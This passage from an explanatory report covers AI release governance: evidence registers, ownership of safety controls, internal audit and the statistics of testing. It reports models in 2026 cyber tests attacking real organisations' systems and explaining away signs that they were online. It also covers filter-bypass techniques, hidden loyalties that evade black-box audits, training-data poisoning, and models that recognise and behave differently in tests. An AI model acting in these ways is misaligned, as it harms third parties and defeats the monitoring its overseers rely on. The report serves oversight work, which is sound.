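A bill of materials is most useful after something goes wrong. If Alder learned that a contractor's data was poisoned, it could search its lists for every model trained on that data, though it would miss any model whose list omitted the data. *AI Model Lifecycle Attestation*, Sharif's draft proposal for an internet standard, points out that CycloneDX and a rival format record a model's lineage without cryptographic verification. A company can partly fix this by putting the list inside a signed in-toto statement, which CycloneDX supports. The signature would show who wrote the list, but not whether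 it is true.

| Record | What a successful check shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on a list of file hashes | Who released the files, and that nobody has changed them since | How the model behaves |
| Signed SLSA provenance | Which platform made the files, how, and from what main inputs | Whether the inputs were good and the producer honest |
| Signed in-toto test result | Which tests the signer reports for this exact version | Whether the tests were suitable |
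| AI bill of materials | Which components and datasets the producer lists | Whether the list is complete and true |

File signatures are less useful when the developer runs the model on its own servers, because the customer never receives a file to check. Sharif writes that no system in production signs each answer to tie it to a particular model version and its training data, and proposes a method for doing so. In the meantime, Alder could send its bundle's hash with each answer, but the bank would have to trust that the hash was correct.

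### When evidence expires

Retraining changes the weights, so the bundle's hash no longer matches the one in the register and software can mark the old entries as stale. Adding a tool also changes the hash if the bundle's manifest lists tools. This matters because Alder-2 passed its hidden-instructions test only after the engineers removed a tool.

A new attack is harder to deal with because nothing in the bundle changes. If a researcher publishes a better way to get past a malware filter, the hash in the register still matches and the signature is still valid, but the recorded refusal rate may now be far higher than the true rate. Software cannot detect this from the register, so the control owner has to follow research on new attacks and decide which entries they affect.

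Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) say in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that evidence about a model's behaviour goes out of date fastest, as attacks and models change. Evidence about surrounding systems, such as access controls and logging, lasts longer, and evidence about who makes decisions lasts longest. They note that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual check of a model's behaviour would span about three releases. A company might start with an expiry of six weeks for tests against attacks, six months for access controls and a year for approval rules, then shorten any period in which results often change.

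Arguments that a model lacks a dangerous ability need particular attention. Delaney and colleagues expect these arguments to weaken as models become more capable, and want developers to account for further training and new tools that could add to a model's abilities. For example, a model might fail to find flaws in a bank's software when tested on its own, but find them when given a code scanner.

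Delaney and colleagues would not require developers to send regulators a new report on internal use for a single new tool or an edited system prompt. A developer would send an updated safety case within 14 days if the means, motive or opportunity for harm had increased, or after a serious and unforeseen incident. A quarterly report would cover small changes that had added up. A register should be stricter, since software can mark an entry as stale with almost no effort, while people have to write a report. Fourteen days is also too long a delay for a release gate, because staff might already be using the riskier model.

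Some tests are too expensive to repeat for every version. Delaney and colleagues allow developers to cite recent results that remain valid, such as results from an experiment on whether a model helps people make biological weapons. The register should keep the original hash and date, and the owner should add a signed explanation of why the result applies to the new version. Copying the old score into a new entry would hide that nobody had tested the new version.

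### Recording failed and missing tests

A failed test should stay in the register after the team fixes the problem. The team adds a new entry for the retest and links it to the failed test and a description of the fix. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends that auditors check whether developers retest models after a fix, including against attacks where relevant.

The test result format in the in-toto documentation has separate lists for tests that passed, failed or produced a warning, but no list for tests that nobody ran. A register therefore needs at least four results: "passed", "failed", "not run" and "void" (for a test that broke before it produced a usable score). A "not run" entry should have an owner and a reason, so that the approver can decide whether the reason is good enough.

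Delaney and colleagues ask developers to explain why they omitted any kind of evidence, because readers otherwise cannot tell whether the omission was deliberate or an oversight. They cite a report on GPT-5 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR explained in the report that some sabotage tests were unnecessary because the model had limited ability to act on its own. Lack of time is also a useful explanation, though it should rarely persuade an approver.

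### Who may see the register

A complete register would show an attacker which defences had failed and which nobody had tested, but a register that nobody outside the company can see does little to persuade customers or regulators. Companies therefore need to give different readers different views of the same entries.

| Reader | What the reader should see | What to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The main claims, results and limits | Trade secrets, and details that would help an attacker |
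| Customer | Entries for the product it uses, their expiry dates and any exceptions that affect it | Secret test questions, and other customers' data |
| Auditor | Raw results, logs and failed attempts, under supervision | Copies to take away |
| Regulator | Reports as complete as reasonably possible, including insider defences | Very little, where the law gives the regulator authority |

Delaney and colleagues propose a single reporting format for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice, which all address risks from developers' internal use of their AI models. Outsiders often know little about these risks because developers use their newest models for weeks or months before any public release. Anthropic's staff, for instance, had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026.

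The proposal separates what developers report about AI misbehaviour from what they report about insiders. The public could read a summary of the reporting on AI misbehaviour, with redactions where necessary. Information about insider defences would go to regulators in a confidential annex. The annex would include how staff qualify for access to a model, roughly how many people have each kind of access, and how many can use versions with weaker safety filters. It would also cover background checks, monitoring, and tests of whether an insider could steal the model with a foreign intelligence service's help.

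Delaney and colleagues argue that publishing these details would give a malicious insider a guide to the defences, and point out that companies rarely publish the results of security break-in tests for the same reason. However, a company with poor defences can hide them from the public by calling them sensitive. The regulator can still see them, but Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that reporting is only as useful as the regulator's ability to assess what it receives. A company could at least publish the annex's date and hash, which would reveal nothing about the contents but would prevent the company from secretly rewriting them after an incident.

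Auditors need more technical detail than the public, which creates a risk of leaks. Gomez and colleagues discuss giving auditors tiered, time-limited access and having them work in a "clean room", a secure environment for examining sensitive material. The company should use such arrangements to give auditors raw results, because they cannot tell whether a control works from policies and organisation charts alone.

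The same caution applies inside the company, where most engineers and AI agents do not need to read the entries on insider defences. Delaney and colleagues advise developers to consider whether a misbehaving AI system could read what they report.

### Three entries for Alder-2

In the invented example, it is now 6 April, three weeks into the six-week trial. Alder wants to offer the assistant to more customers, and the approver opens these three entries.

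| Field | Hidden instructions | Malware requests | Password checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant does not change files on the orders of text hidden in them | The assistant refuses at least 98% of malware requests | The assistant writes secure password checks |
| Control | The bundle has no tool for writing to files | Malware filter | Training on secure code |
| Evidence | Signed log: no changes in 400 cases | Signed log: 990 refusals in 1,000 requests | Spreadsheet: 97% of 300 answers secure |
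| Version tested | 7c1e…, the live bundle | 7c1e…, the live bundle | "Alder-2", with no hash |
| Method and limits | Planted instructions in files; does not cover harmful suggestions | Known attacks as of 9 March | Not recorded |
| Producer | Test pipeline | Test pipeline | Unknown |
| Reviewer | R. Lind, full log | R. Lind, sample of 100 | None |
| Owner | K. Brandt | J. Marsh | T. Osei |
| Date | 9 March | 9 March | Unknown; file last saved 12 February |
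| Expiry | 27 April, or any change to the tools | 27 April, or a relevant new attack | None set |
| Open exceptions | None | None | None recorded |
| Status | Sound | Stale since 2 April | Unsupported |

The approver can rely on the entry about hidden instructions, but only for what it covers. It does not cover the harmful changes that the assistant suggested in 19 of the 400 cases, which need their own entry before Alder expands the trial.

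The entry about malware requests has a matching hash, a valid signature and three weeks before it expires. But on 2 April a researcher published a way to get past similar filters by splitting a request across several files. Marsh marked the entry as stale the same day. He now has to add the new attack to the test and rerun it, and the approver has to decide whether the trial can continue in the meantime.

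The password claim matters most to the bank, which is considering the assistant for its payment systems. The 97% score may be accurate, or it may come from an earlier model or from 300 answers that someone picked because they looked good. Osei could sign the spreadsheet today, but her signature would show only that she had the file in April. She needs to have the pipeline run a documented test on the live bundle, and Alder should not quote the score to the bank until then.

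## Who should own each control?

An organisation has to decide what a control's owner does, what she needs to do it and who checks the result. Every entry in an evidence register has a field for the owner, and a hurried team may enter the name of whoever last edited the file. That person may not know she owns the control, and may have no power to fix it when it fails.

### Four roles that people confuse

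When a company uses a filter to block requests for malware, engineers build the filter and rerun its tests. The control owner is accountable for whether it works. A more senior person decides whether the company can accept the residual risk from requests that still get through. Someone outside the team tests the filter without relying on the engineers' account of it.

People confuse these roles partly because "responsible" can describe all of them. If a manager says the safety team is responsible for the filter, the engineers may think they only have to maintain the code, while the product lead may think the safety team has accepted the risk on her behalf.

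One person can sometimes hold two of the roles. In a small company, the engineer who maintains a filter can also own it. She should not accept the residual risk, though, and she cannot be the independent checker, because in either role she would be judging her own work. Her filter might block 98% of malware requests, as designed, and the other 2% might still be too dangerous to accept.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company separated ownership from review. In April 2026 it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and scoring software it uses to train models through rewards. The environments' owners tested and fixed their own work, but each fixed environment had to pass a separate review before the company could train on it again. Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments for problems. It also found that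 human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training for longer. Reviewers should therefore record why they dismiss a warning, and a colleague should re-examine a sample of those decisions.

### What makes ownership real

In P-SSCRM, a framework for managing software supply-chain risk, one objective of *G.2.3 Roles and responsibilities* is to make ownership of security controls "established and visible" across the organisation and within each team. An engineer who finds a broken filter at midnight should be able to look up whom to call. The owner has to be one person, because nobody may be reading a team's shared inbox at that hour.

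The owner also needs authority to stop the work that the control protects. If Marsh, who owns the malware filter at the invented developer Alder, has to ask the product lead before switching off the assistant, a fault he finds on Friday evening may last until Monday. It makes sense to let an owner stop the work alone but require the approver's agreement to restart it. Some stops will be false alarms. The company should review these without punishing people for them, or owners will start to wait until they are certain.

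A control owner also needs staff time, money and, for AI models, enough computing power to rerun the tests. Some repairs are too large for any control owner to order. In spring 2026, for example, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set conditions that each team had to meet before returning to its old job. Owners need a quick way to reach an executive who can provide help on that scale.

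Every owner needs a deputy with the same access and the same authority to stop work. The company can test this by running a drill while the owner is on holiday. When an owner changes jobs, the control should remain hers until a successor signs for it. If she leaves suddenly, it should pass to her manager automatically, and the register should show that the control needs a permanent owner.

Finally, the owner must report a failure within a fixed time to the approver and to someone outside her chain of command. Otherwise, a manager with a launch date could block the report. An organisation can quickly test ownership by asking the owner when her control last failed and what she would switch off if it failed today. If she has no idea, she probably has the title of owner without doing the job.

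### Charts, lines, executives and committees

A *RACI chart*, one of several standard ways to divide responsibility, is a table of tasks and people. It shows who does the work (responsible), who answers for the result (accountable), whom the team consults beforehand and whom it informs afterwards. Each task should have exactly one accountable person, so a control without an owner appears as a row without an A. The standard letters do not cover accepting residual risk or checking independently, so an organisation should add a column for each. Charts also tend to fill up with people to consult, some of whom may come to believe they have a veto.

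The *three lines model*, which is common in banking, assigns whole departments to one of three lines. Operating teams manage the risks that their own work creates. Risk and compliance staff advise those teams, monitor them and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors examine both groups and report to the board. The model's main strength is that people who did not do the work always check it. Its weakness is that each line may be less careful because it expects the others to catch mistakes. The boundaries can also be unclear at an AI developer. A safety team that builds a malware filter is the operating team for that filter, so another group has to check it.

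A company can also make a single executive accountable for all its safeguards. Staff and regulators know whom to ask, and the executive has a personal reason to ask hard questions. But she may be several levels away from the people who understand how those safeguards work, and after an incident the company can dismiss her without fixing the fault.

Junior staff are even easier to blame. When an xAI engineering lead blamed a rogue employee for the February 2025 change to Grok's prompt, he did not say who was responsible for a system that let one employee make the change. A written record gives some protection against scapegoating. If Marsh asks for another engineer to keep the filter up to date and an executive refuses, the register should include the request, the refusal and the executive's name.

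A committee brings more expertise to a decision than a single approver and is harder for one executive to pressure. Its best-known failure is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member does less because the others are there. Suppose a single approver reads a long test report closely 90% of the time, while each member of a six-person committee does so only 30% of the time. If the members act independently, the chance that nobody reads the report closely is about 12% with the committee and 10% with the single approver. If each member reads it closely half the time, the committee's figure falls below 2%. A committee can therefore be safer or riskier than one person, depending on how much its members rely on each other. Giving each member a section to read and sign for would help.

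An organisation can combine these ownership models. A chart can list a named owner for each control, separate lines can provide the checks, and one executive can be accountable for ensuring the chart has no gaps.

### The EU code's division of responsibility

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the EU's code of practice that covers *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk obligations. Under Commitment 8, signatories define "clear responsibilities" for managing these risks at all levels of the organisation. They can choose their own structure, but the code presumes that a company has met this part of the commitment if it adopts the arrangement below, as appropriate to its risks.

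| Responsibility | Who holds it | Simpler version for smaller companies |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or a suitable independent body | Mainly one board member |
| Ownership | Executives who run activities such as research or product development, with parts assigned to operational managers | No separate version |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive who does not run those activities, such as a chief risk officer | At least one executive |
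| Assurance | A person such as a head of internal audit, with an audit team and outside help as appropriate | Periodic assessment by the board |

This closely resembles the three lines model, with the board above it. The code makes the heads of research and product own the risks because their decisions create them. These heads also have the strongest reasons to want a launch, so in a larger company the executive responsible for monitoring must not run research or product development.

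The arrangement has two gaps for a release gate. Accepting residual risk is not a separate responsibility, so the head of product could both manage a risk and judge it small enough to accept, unless the company's own rules prevent this. The code also assigns responsibility for risks and processes rather than individual safeguards, so a company could give all four responsibilities to capable executives and still have nobody responsible for the malware filter.

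Signatories also commit to providing the people, money, information and computing power these roles need. The European Commission text does not include authority to stop a release in that list. Its examples of a healthy risk culture do include staff saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and a company not retaliating against people who report systemic risks to the authorities.

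### Internal audit at an AI developer

Gomez and colleagues wrote their paper on internal audit partly to help companies carry out Commitment 8. They describe an audit function that reports directly to the board and is separate from the product and safety teams. A chief audit executive proposes an audit plan based on the company's largest risks, and the board approves it. The board should also decide the audit executive's pay and dismissal, because auditors may hesitate to criticise a chief executive who controls their jobs.

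The auditors can work at three levels. A model-level audit checks whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect the model's actual behaviour and whether filters withstand attacks. It gives the most direct evidence, but it needs scarce specialists and can delay a release. A system-level audit covers the safeguards around the model, such as access controls, logging and incident response, and ordinary IT auditors already have many of the skills for it. A governance-level audit checks whether the right people made each decision with the right information. It costs the least, but it can give false reassurance. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

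A company can employ its own auditors, hire a firm or combine the two. Its own auditors know the systems and can examine secret material without sending it outside. However, outsiders may question their independence, and an engineer who becomes an auditor may have to audit a control she helped design. An outside firm can start quickly and may look more independent, but the company has to share sensitive information with it, and the firm may be reluctant to criticise a client that also buys its consulting services. A company can change its arrangement over time. Between 2018 and 2024, the UK bank Monzo moved from a fully outsourced audit function to a mixed one, and then to one that was largely in-house.

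Gomez and colleagues favour keeping a chief audit executive inside the company who can bring in outside specialists. This seems sensible for a developer with secrets to protect, although they warn that a mixed team can leave it unclear who owns the findings. The contract with the specialists should therefore state who has to follow up each finding.

Interviews and incident records can reveal whether staff follow the written rules. In the Boeing 737 MAX case, audits found that staff had systematically failed to follow documented procedures. If a company withholds technical evidence, Gomez and colleagues want auditors to say openly that they can give only *limited assurance*, a weaker conclusion than the *reasonable assurance* they normally aim for.

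They also list sample tests that an auditor could run. The right-hand column below adds what a bad result might reveal about ownership.

| Evidence | What the auditor does | What a bad result might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Looks for decisions that the framework stopped or changed | Nobody has used the authority to stop work |
| Board and risk committee minutes | Checks whether a model went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns | Someone accepted a risk without recording it |
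| Model weights | Verifies that the tested version matches the deployed one | Nobody owns the step between testing and release |
| Change logs for training code | Looks for unauthorised or undocumented changes | Engineers can bypass the owner |
| Reports of simulated attacks | Checks whether fixes address the cause or only the prompts that the testers used | The owner is fixing the score instead of the control |
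| Incident reports | Verifies that each incident led to an appropriate response | Nobody had to act on the report |

Internal audits take a lot of time. An illustrative plan in the paper sets aside 100 days for an audit of tests for dangerous cyber abilities, 100 for safety filters and 80 for incident response. The company could order a narrower review of an unexpected problem, but that takes six to eight weeks, which is too slow for a release decision due the following week. Internal audit can therefore check whether the gate works over time, but it cannot replace the independent checker at the gate.

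Gomez and colleagues base their design on practice in other industries and do not report a trial of it at an AI developer. Their sample tests also focus on the developer's own records and systems, but some of the most serious control failures of 2026 happened on a contractor's network.

### Who owned network isolation?

In 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. All three developers were using test environments from the same contractor, Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). The task was to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden information. Developers run such tests without some of the usual safeguards to measure what a model can do. The main protection for everyone else is then to isolate the test network from the internet,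 but these networks were connected to it.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. Anthropic had told its models they had no internet access, and it says neither company knew this was false. It acknowledges that either company could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, for example by checking the connections before the tests and monitoring the logs during them. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs only after OpenAI disclosed a different kind of failure, in which models had exploited an unknown flaw to break out of a sealed test environment. The review found three incidents, and the two affected organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

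OpenAI also described a misconfigured test environment. In one test, according to the statement Willison (2026) quotes, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, which the model attacked. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reports that OpenAI attributed the misconfiguration to Irregular. According to ComplexDiscovery, Meta confirmed that a mistake by its evaluator had given the Muse Spark 1.1 model internet access and that the model had exploited a weakness at another company. Meta has not confirmed a press report that the model also altered that company's internal systems.

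Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that internet access "was unintentionally made available", a phrase that doesn't identify who did this. Irregular also stressed that the models had not escaped from a sealed environment, and told Semafor that there were no "current open issues". The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that security experts thought the company had left key questions unanswered, including how many incidents there had been.

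Under the four roles, Irregular was in the best position to own the isolation of the environments because it provided them. The developers had chosen to test models without the usual safeguards, so they should have explicitly accepted the residual risk. They should also have checked the isolation themselves, which they could have done with a simple program that tried to reach an outside address before each test and cancelled the test if it connected. Neither Anthropic's July account nor its August follow-up identifies a person at either company who was accountable for ensuring the connection was closed.

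The developers have a partial defence, because a customer can reasonably expect a specialist contractor to keep models off the internet during tests. Matthew Mittelsteadt of IAPS told Semafor that doing so is a matter of "basic control measures". But the organisations that the models attacked had no say in the choice of contractor. Each developer may also have been less inclined to check Irregular's work because other leading developers trusted it.

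Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Its security drive that spring had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all", plausibly because companies tend to list controls by going through the systems they run, which don't include a contractor's network. Something similar may have happened with the platforms where contractors rate the company's models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's first risk report had not considered those platforms as a source of risk. Either the lack of an owner or an oversight by the owner could explain that omission.

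US Representative Casar's office complained in a letter that the earliest break-in then known, from April, had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth, from January, which it had found only in August. A control owner with a duty to look for failures might have found the break-ins sooner, if they could read the contractor's logs.

Since then, Irregular has cut off internet access for the models it tests, according to a person who spoke to Semafor. Anthropic has asked partners that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to isolate their environments by default, verify the isolation before every evaluation and monitor the model throughout. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is a good approach to repairs, because each company then fixes what it can instead of waiting for the other. But the new practices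 assign duties to organisations, so each contract still needs a named person on both sides.

Closing the network would not have corrected the models' behaviour, which needs a separate control with its own owner. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models. It later concluded that the models had also been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another case, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test where the testers had deliberately given it internet access. An owner for network isolation could not have prevented those actions. Someone needed to own the limits on what the model could do online and have the power to stop it.

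The later investigation also illustrates why checkers should not depend on the accounts of those they check. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the event. They would have missed the incident that most concerned Anthropic, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

### The owners of Alder-2's controls

In the invented example, Alder wants an outside firm to test Alder-2 before more customers get the assistant. The firm will switch off the malware filter and measure how well the model can attack computers. Before the test starts, the approver asks for a table of everyone who holds a role for each control.

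| Control | Does the work | Owner and deputy | Accepts residual risk | Checks independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware filter | Filter engineers | J. Marsh; A. Novak | Approver | R. Lind |
| No tool for writing to files | Product engineers | K. Brandt; P. Silva | Approver | R. Lind |
| Training on secure code | Data engineers | T. Osei; no deputy | Nobody yet | Nobody yet |
| Signature check before publication | Release engineers | D. Weiss; M. Okafor | Head of security | Outside auditor |
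| Closed network during outside tests | The test firm's engineers | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

The row for secure code helps explain why Osei has only an old spreadsheet to support the claim about password checks. Nobody was assigned to check it, and nobody could take over when Osei was busy. The approver gives Osei a deputy, asks Lind to review the new test, and will not accept the risk of weak password checks until seeing the result.

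The missing owner in the last row is more urgent. Alder's security team assumed the test firm would close the network. The firm's contract says Alder will specify its network requirements, but Alder never did. The manager who signed the contract dealt only with the price and dates. They all did their own jobs, but Alder-2 could still have run with its filter off on a network connected to the internet.

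The approver puts the test on hold and names S. Ruiz, an infrastructure engineer, as Alder's owner of the control, with a deputy. The test firm appoints one of its own engineers to be responsible for the network settings. Either engineer can stop the test at any time, and each must tell the other about a failure within an hour. Before every run, a program will try to reach an address outside the network, and Lind will check its logs. The approver accepts in writing the remaining risk that the model finds an unknown way out of the network. The contract with the bank will need a similar division of controls between seller and buyer.

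On the first attempt, the program reaches the outside address through a connection the firm had left open for software updates. Ruiz cancels the run, the firm's engineer closes the connection, and Ruiz records the failed check in the register.

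## How much can a passed test tell the people at the gate?

A test can miss the most important fault even when the control it supports has an owner, a deputy and an independent checker. How much a clean result should reassure an approver depends on how common the fault is and how often the test would find it.

More testing helps to find rare faults that occur more or less at random, although even after 1,000 clean runs the true fault rate could be as high as about 0.3%. But a *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a company's name, so even a million runs without the trigger would not reveal it.

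### What a clean result is worth

In an invented example, 1% of 10,000 candidate models are compromised, meaning that someone has planted a hidden behaviour in them. A test catches 60% of the compromised models and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. The same arithmetic applies to any test.

| Result | Compromised models | Other models | Chance that a model with this result is compromised |
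|---|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Alarm | 60 | 495 | About 11% |
| Clean | 40 | 9,405 | About 0.42% |
| Clean, then clean again on a second, independent test | 16 | 8,935 | About 0.18% |

A clean result cuts the probability of a problem by a little more than half, from one in 100 to about one in 236. An alarm raises it from one in 100 to about 11 in 100, so the model is still probably fine. False alarms outnumber real ones, as they do when a company monitors its staff for signs of sabotage, but an approver should still investigate every alarm.

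The second test lowers the probability to 0.18% only if the two tests are independent, meaning that a compromised model that passed the first is no more likely than any other compromised model to pass the second. Two tests that share most of their prompts are far from independent. If they are fully correlated, the same models pass both and the probability stays at 0.42%. Most pairs of tests fall in between. Suppose 30 of the 40 compromised models that passed the first test respond only to a trigger that neither test contains. The second test might catch six of the other ten, and with its usual rate of false alarms, the probability would fall only to about 0.38%.

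The answer also depends heavily on the assumption that 1% of models are compromised. If the share were 10%, a model with one clean result would still have about a 4.5% chance of being compromised. Nobody knows the true share, because undetected backdoors can't be counted.

### When to hold a release for another test

An approver can estimate whether another test is worth the delay. Let p1 be the probability that the model is compromised now, and p2 the probability that it is compromised if it also passes the next test. She should hold the release for the test if (p1 − p2) × loss exceeds the cost of delay, where loss is the harm from releasing a compromised model.

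In the invented example, Alder wants to widen the trial of Alder-2, and one audit for hidden behaviour has come back clean. A second, independent audit would take two weeks and cost $800,000 in fees and lost sales. Alder estimates that a compromised coding assistant would cost the company and its customers $500 million. The second audit is then worth (0.42% − 0.18%) × $500 million, or about $1.2 million, so Alder should wait. Waiting is still worthwhile after allowing for false alarms, because the second audit has about a 5% chance of raising an alarm, which would add roughly $125,000 to the expected cost if an investigation cost $2.4 million.

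With a loss of $200 million, the audit would be worth just under $500,000, and Alder should go ahead. It should also go ahead if the second audit overlapped so much with the first that it lowered the probability only to 0.38%, since even with the larger loss the audit would then be worth about $200,000. Alder would do better to spend the money on a different kind of test.

The weakness of this rule is that its inputs are guesses. If the share of compromised models at the start were 5% instead of 1%, the second audit would be worth about $6 million. Much of the loss may also fall on people who have no say in the decision, such as the customers of a bank that uses Alder-2. Probably no one could put a credible price on the loss from a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and a team that wants to launch can always pick a low one.

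This is probably why some frameworks use fixed limits for the gravest risks. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie decisions about deployment, safeguards and monitoring to risk thresholds. Such a limit can work like a blocking condition, so a model over it waits for stronger safeguards whatever the consequences of the delay. A limit in the wrong place can delay a useful model for little gain in safety. Fixed limits also do not solve the problem with tests, because evaluations inform the thresholds, and a model whose dangerous ability no test reveals will appear to be under the limit.

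### Auditing a finished model for a hidden loyalty

A 60% chance of detection looks optimistic for at least one kind of hidden behaviour. A model with a *secret loyalty* covertly advances the interests of a particular person or organisation, its *principal*, while otherwise appearing normal. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built models with a limited version of such a loyalty and tried to detect it. The models encouraged users towards extreme, harmful acts that would benefit one politician, but only if the user already held extreme views of a particular kind. The main models, which came in three sizes, showed this behaviour in about 70% of new conversations that met this condition and in at most one in 40 that did not.

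The audits were *black-box*, meaning the auditor could read what the model wrote but not examine its weights. Lamerton and Roger used five techniques with fixed prompts, such as asking the model directly about its loyalties and writing the start of an answer for it to complete. They also varied what the auditor knew beforehand. At the lowest level, the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives. At the highest, the auditor knew both the principal and the condition that set off the behaviour. They collected 30 responses for each combination of technique, model and level of knowledge.

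No technique found the loyalty until the auditor knew who the principal was. Knowing which kind of user triggered it did not help. Without the principal's identity, none of the 3,150 responses across the seven altered models led to a detection. Once the auditor knew the principal, the best result for any technique on any model was 17%, and most combinations of technique and model still produced no detections.

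Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model, also failed to tell altered models from unaltered ones until it was given the principal, and even then the difference was small. When it was also given the condition, people who read the transcripts found the behaviour in 40% to 70% of audits of the four models with the most concentrated training data. But the smallest unaltered model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits. An auditor therefore needs an unaltered version of the same model for comparison, and a developer should keep one.

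If a test never flags any model, compromised or not, passing it leaves the 1% in the earlier calculation unchanged, however often someone repeats the test. An auditor could instead test every plausible pair of principal and condition. With 100 principals, 50 conditions and 20 audits of each pair, that would take 100,000 audits. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search impractical unless the auditor can first narrow down the candidates.

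Hidden loyalties may still be detectable despite these results. The models were small by current standards, with at most 32 billion weights. The loyalty also appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the test conversations that another AI model, Grok-4, generated for the study, so some audits may have failed because the models showed little of it. Lamerton and Roger think a well-resourced attacker could make the behaviour more reliable, which would make it more dangerous but perhaps also easier to catch. They did not examine the weights, but they cite earlier work in which simple measurements inside a model detected other backdoors, and suggest that such methods may succeed where theirs failed.

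### Searching the training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success checking the training data than the finished models. They trained three of the models on data in which harmless conversations heavily outnumbered the poisoned ones. An AI monitor (Claude Haiku 4.5) read 100 random conversations from each dataset and rated how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5. The table lists the conversations that got a 5.

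| Poisoned share of the dataset | Expected number of poisoned conversations in the sample | Rated 5 | Rated 5 and poisoned | Rated 5 but harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 (71%) | 2 |
| 6.25% | 6 | 5 | 3 (60%) | 2 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 3 | 1 (33%) | 2 |

The counts are so small that one in three is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 6% to 79%. But the pattern is what we would expect from false alarms, because the monitor wrongly gave a 5 to two harmless conversations each time while the number of poisoned ones to find kept falling. Its alarms became less trustworthy, even though it may have been no worse at recognising poisoned conversations.

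Lamerton and Roger argue that one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. That is reasonable for a small fine-tuning dataset, but pre-training data is a much harder case. Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to implant a backdoor in models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They take this to suggest that a small number of documents could poison a model of any size, although the largest current models are far larger than those tested.

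If the number of documents an attacker needs stays about the same, poisoned documents make up a smaller share of the dataset as it grows. In a dataset of 100 million documents, 250 would be one in 400,000, and someone who read a random 10,000 would have about a 2.5% chance of seeing even one. A monitor as accurate as the one in the experiment might flag 100 of the 250, along with about two million harmless documents. That is a crude extrapolation from 300 conversations, but a monitor would have to be far more precise before people could check its alarms by hand. Records of where data came from narrow the search, because a developer that has traced and vetted most of its sources can concentrate on the rest.

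The monitor's task was also fairly easy, because the poisoned conversations openly encouraged extreme acts. Code with a slightly weak password check would stand out much less. Lamerton and Roger warn that attackers may be able to craft training data that evades monitoring entirely.

### Models that recognise tests

Even a test that contains the right trigger can mislead if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently as a result. The ability to recognise tests is called *evaluation awareness*, and developers now treat it as a serious obstacle to measuring safety. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, describes three kinds of measurement (fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that search for failures) and explains where each falls short.

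OpenAI says its models get better at detecting evaluations with each generation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Stronger models more easily notice synthetic data, inconsistent responses from tools, and obstacles that seem planted. A test environment that looked realistic to one generation can therefore look artificial to the next. Models can recognise even a simulation based on real, anonymised conversations if the simulated tools respond inconsistently. As a result, a developer may overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave in real use.

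*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six models it studied did worse in a test than in production, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. According to Infobae, the test measured whether the models respected warnings, and the comparison came from similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. People usually worry about the opposite, that a model will behave better when it notices a test.

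The models' written reasoning suggests an explanation. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real tasks. When it correctly identified the test as being about respecting warnings, the model succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% when it identified the aim as resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen then told the models about the test to find out whether these guesses affected behaviour. Saying only that it was an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted the success rate substantially in opposite directions. Infobae notes that the test and real cases were only approximately matched and that six models is a small sample.

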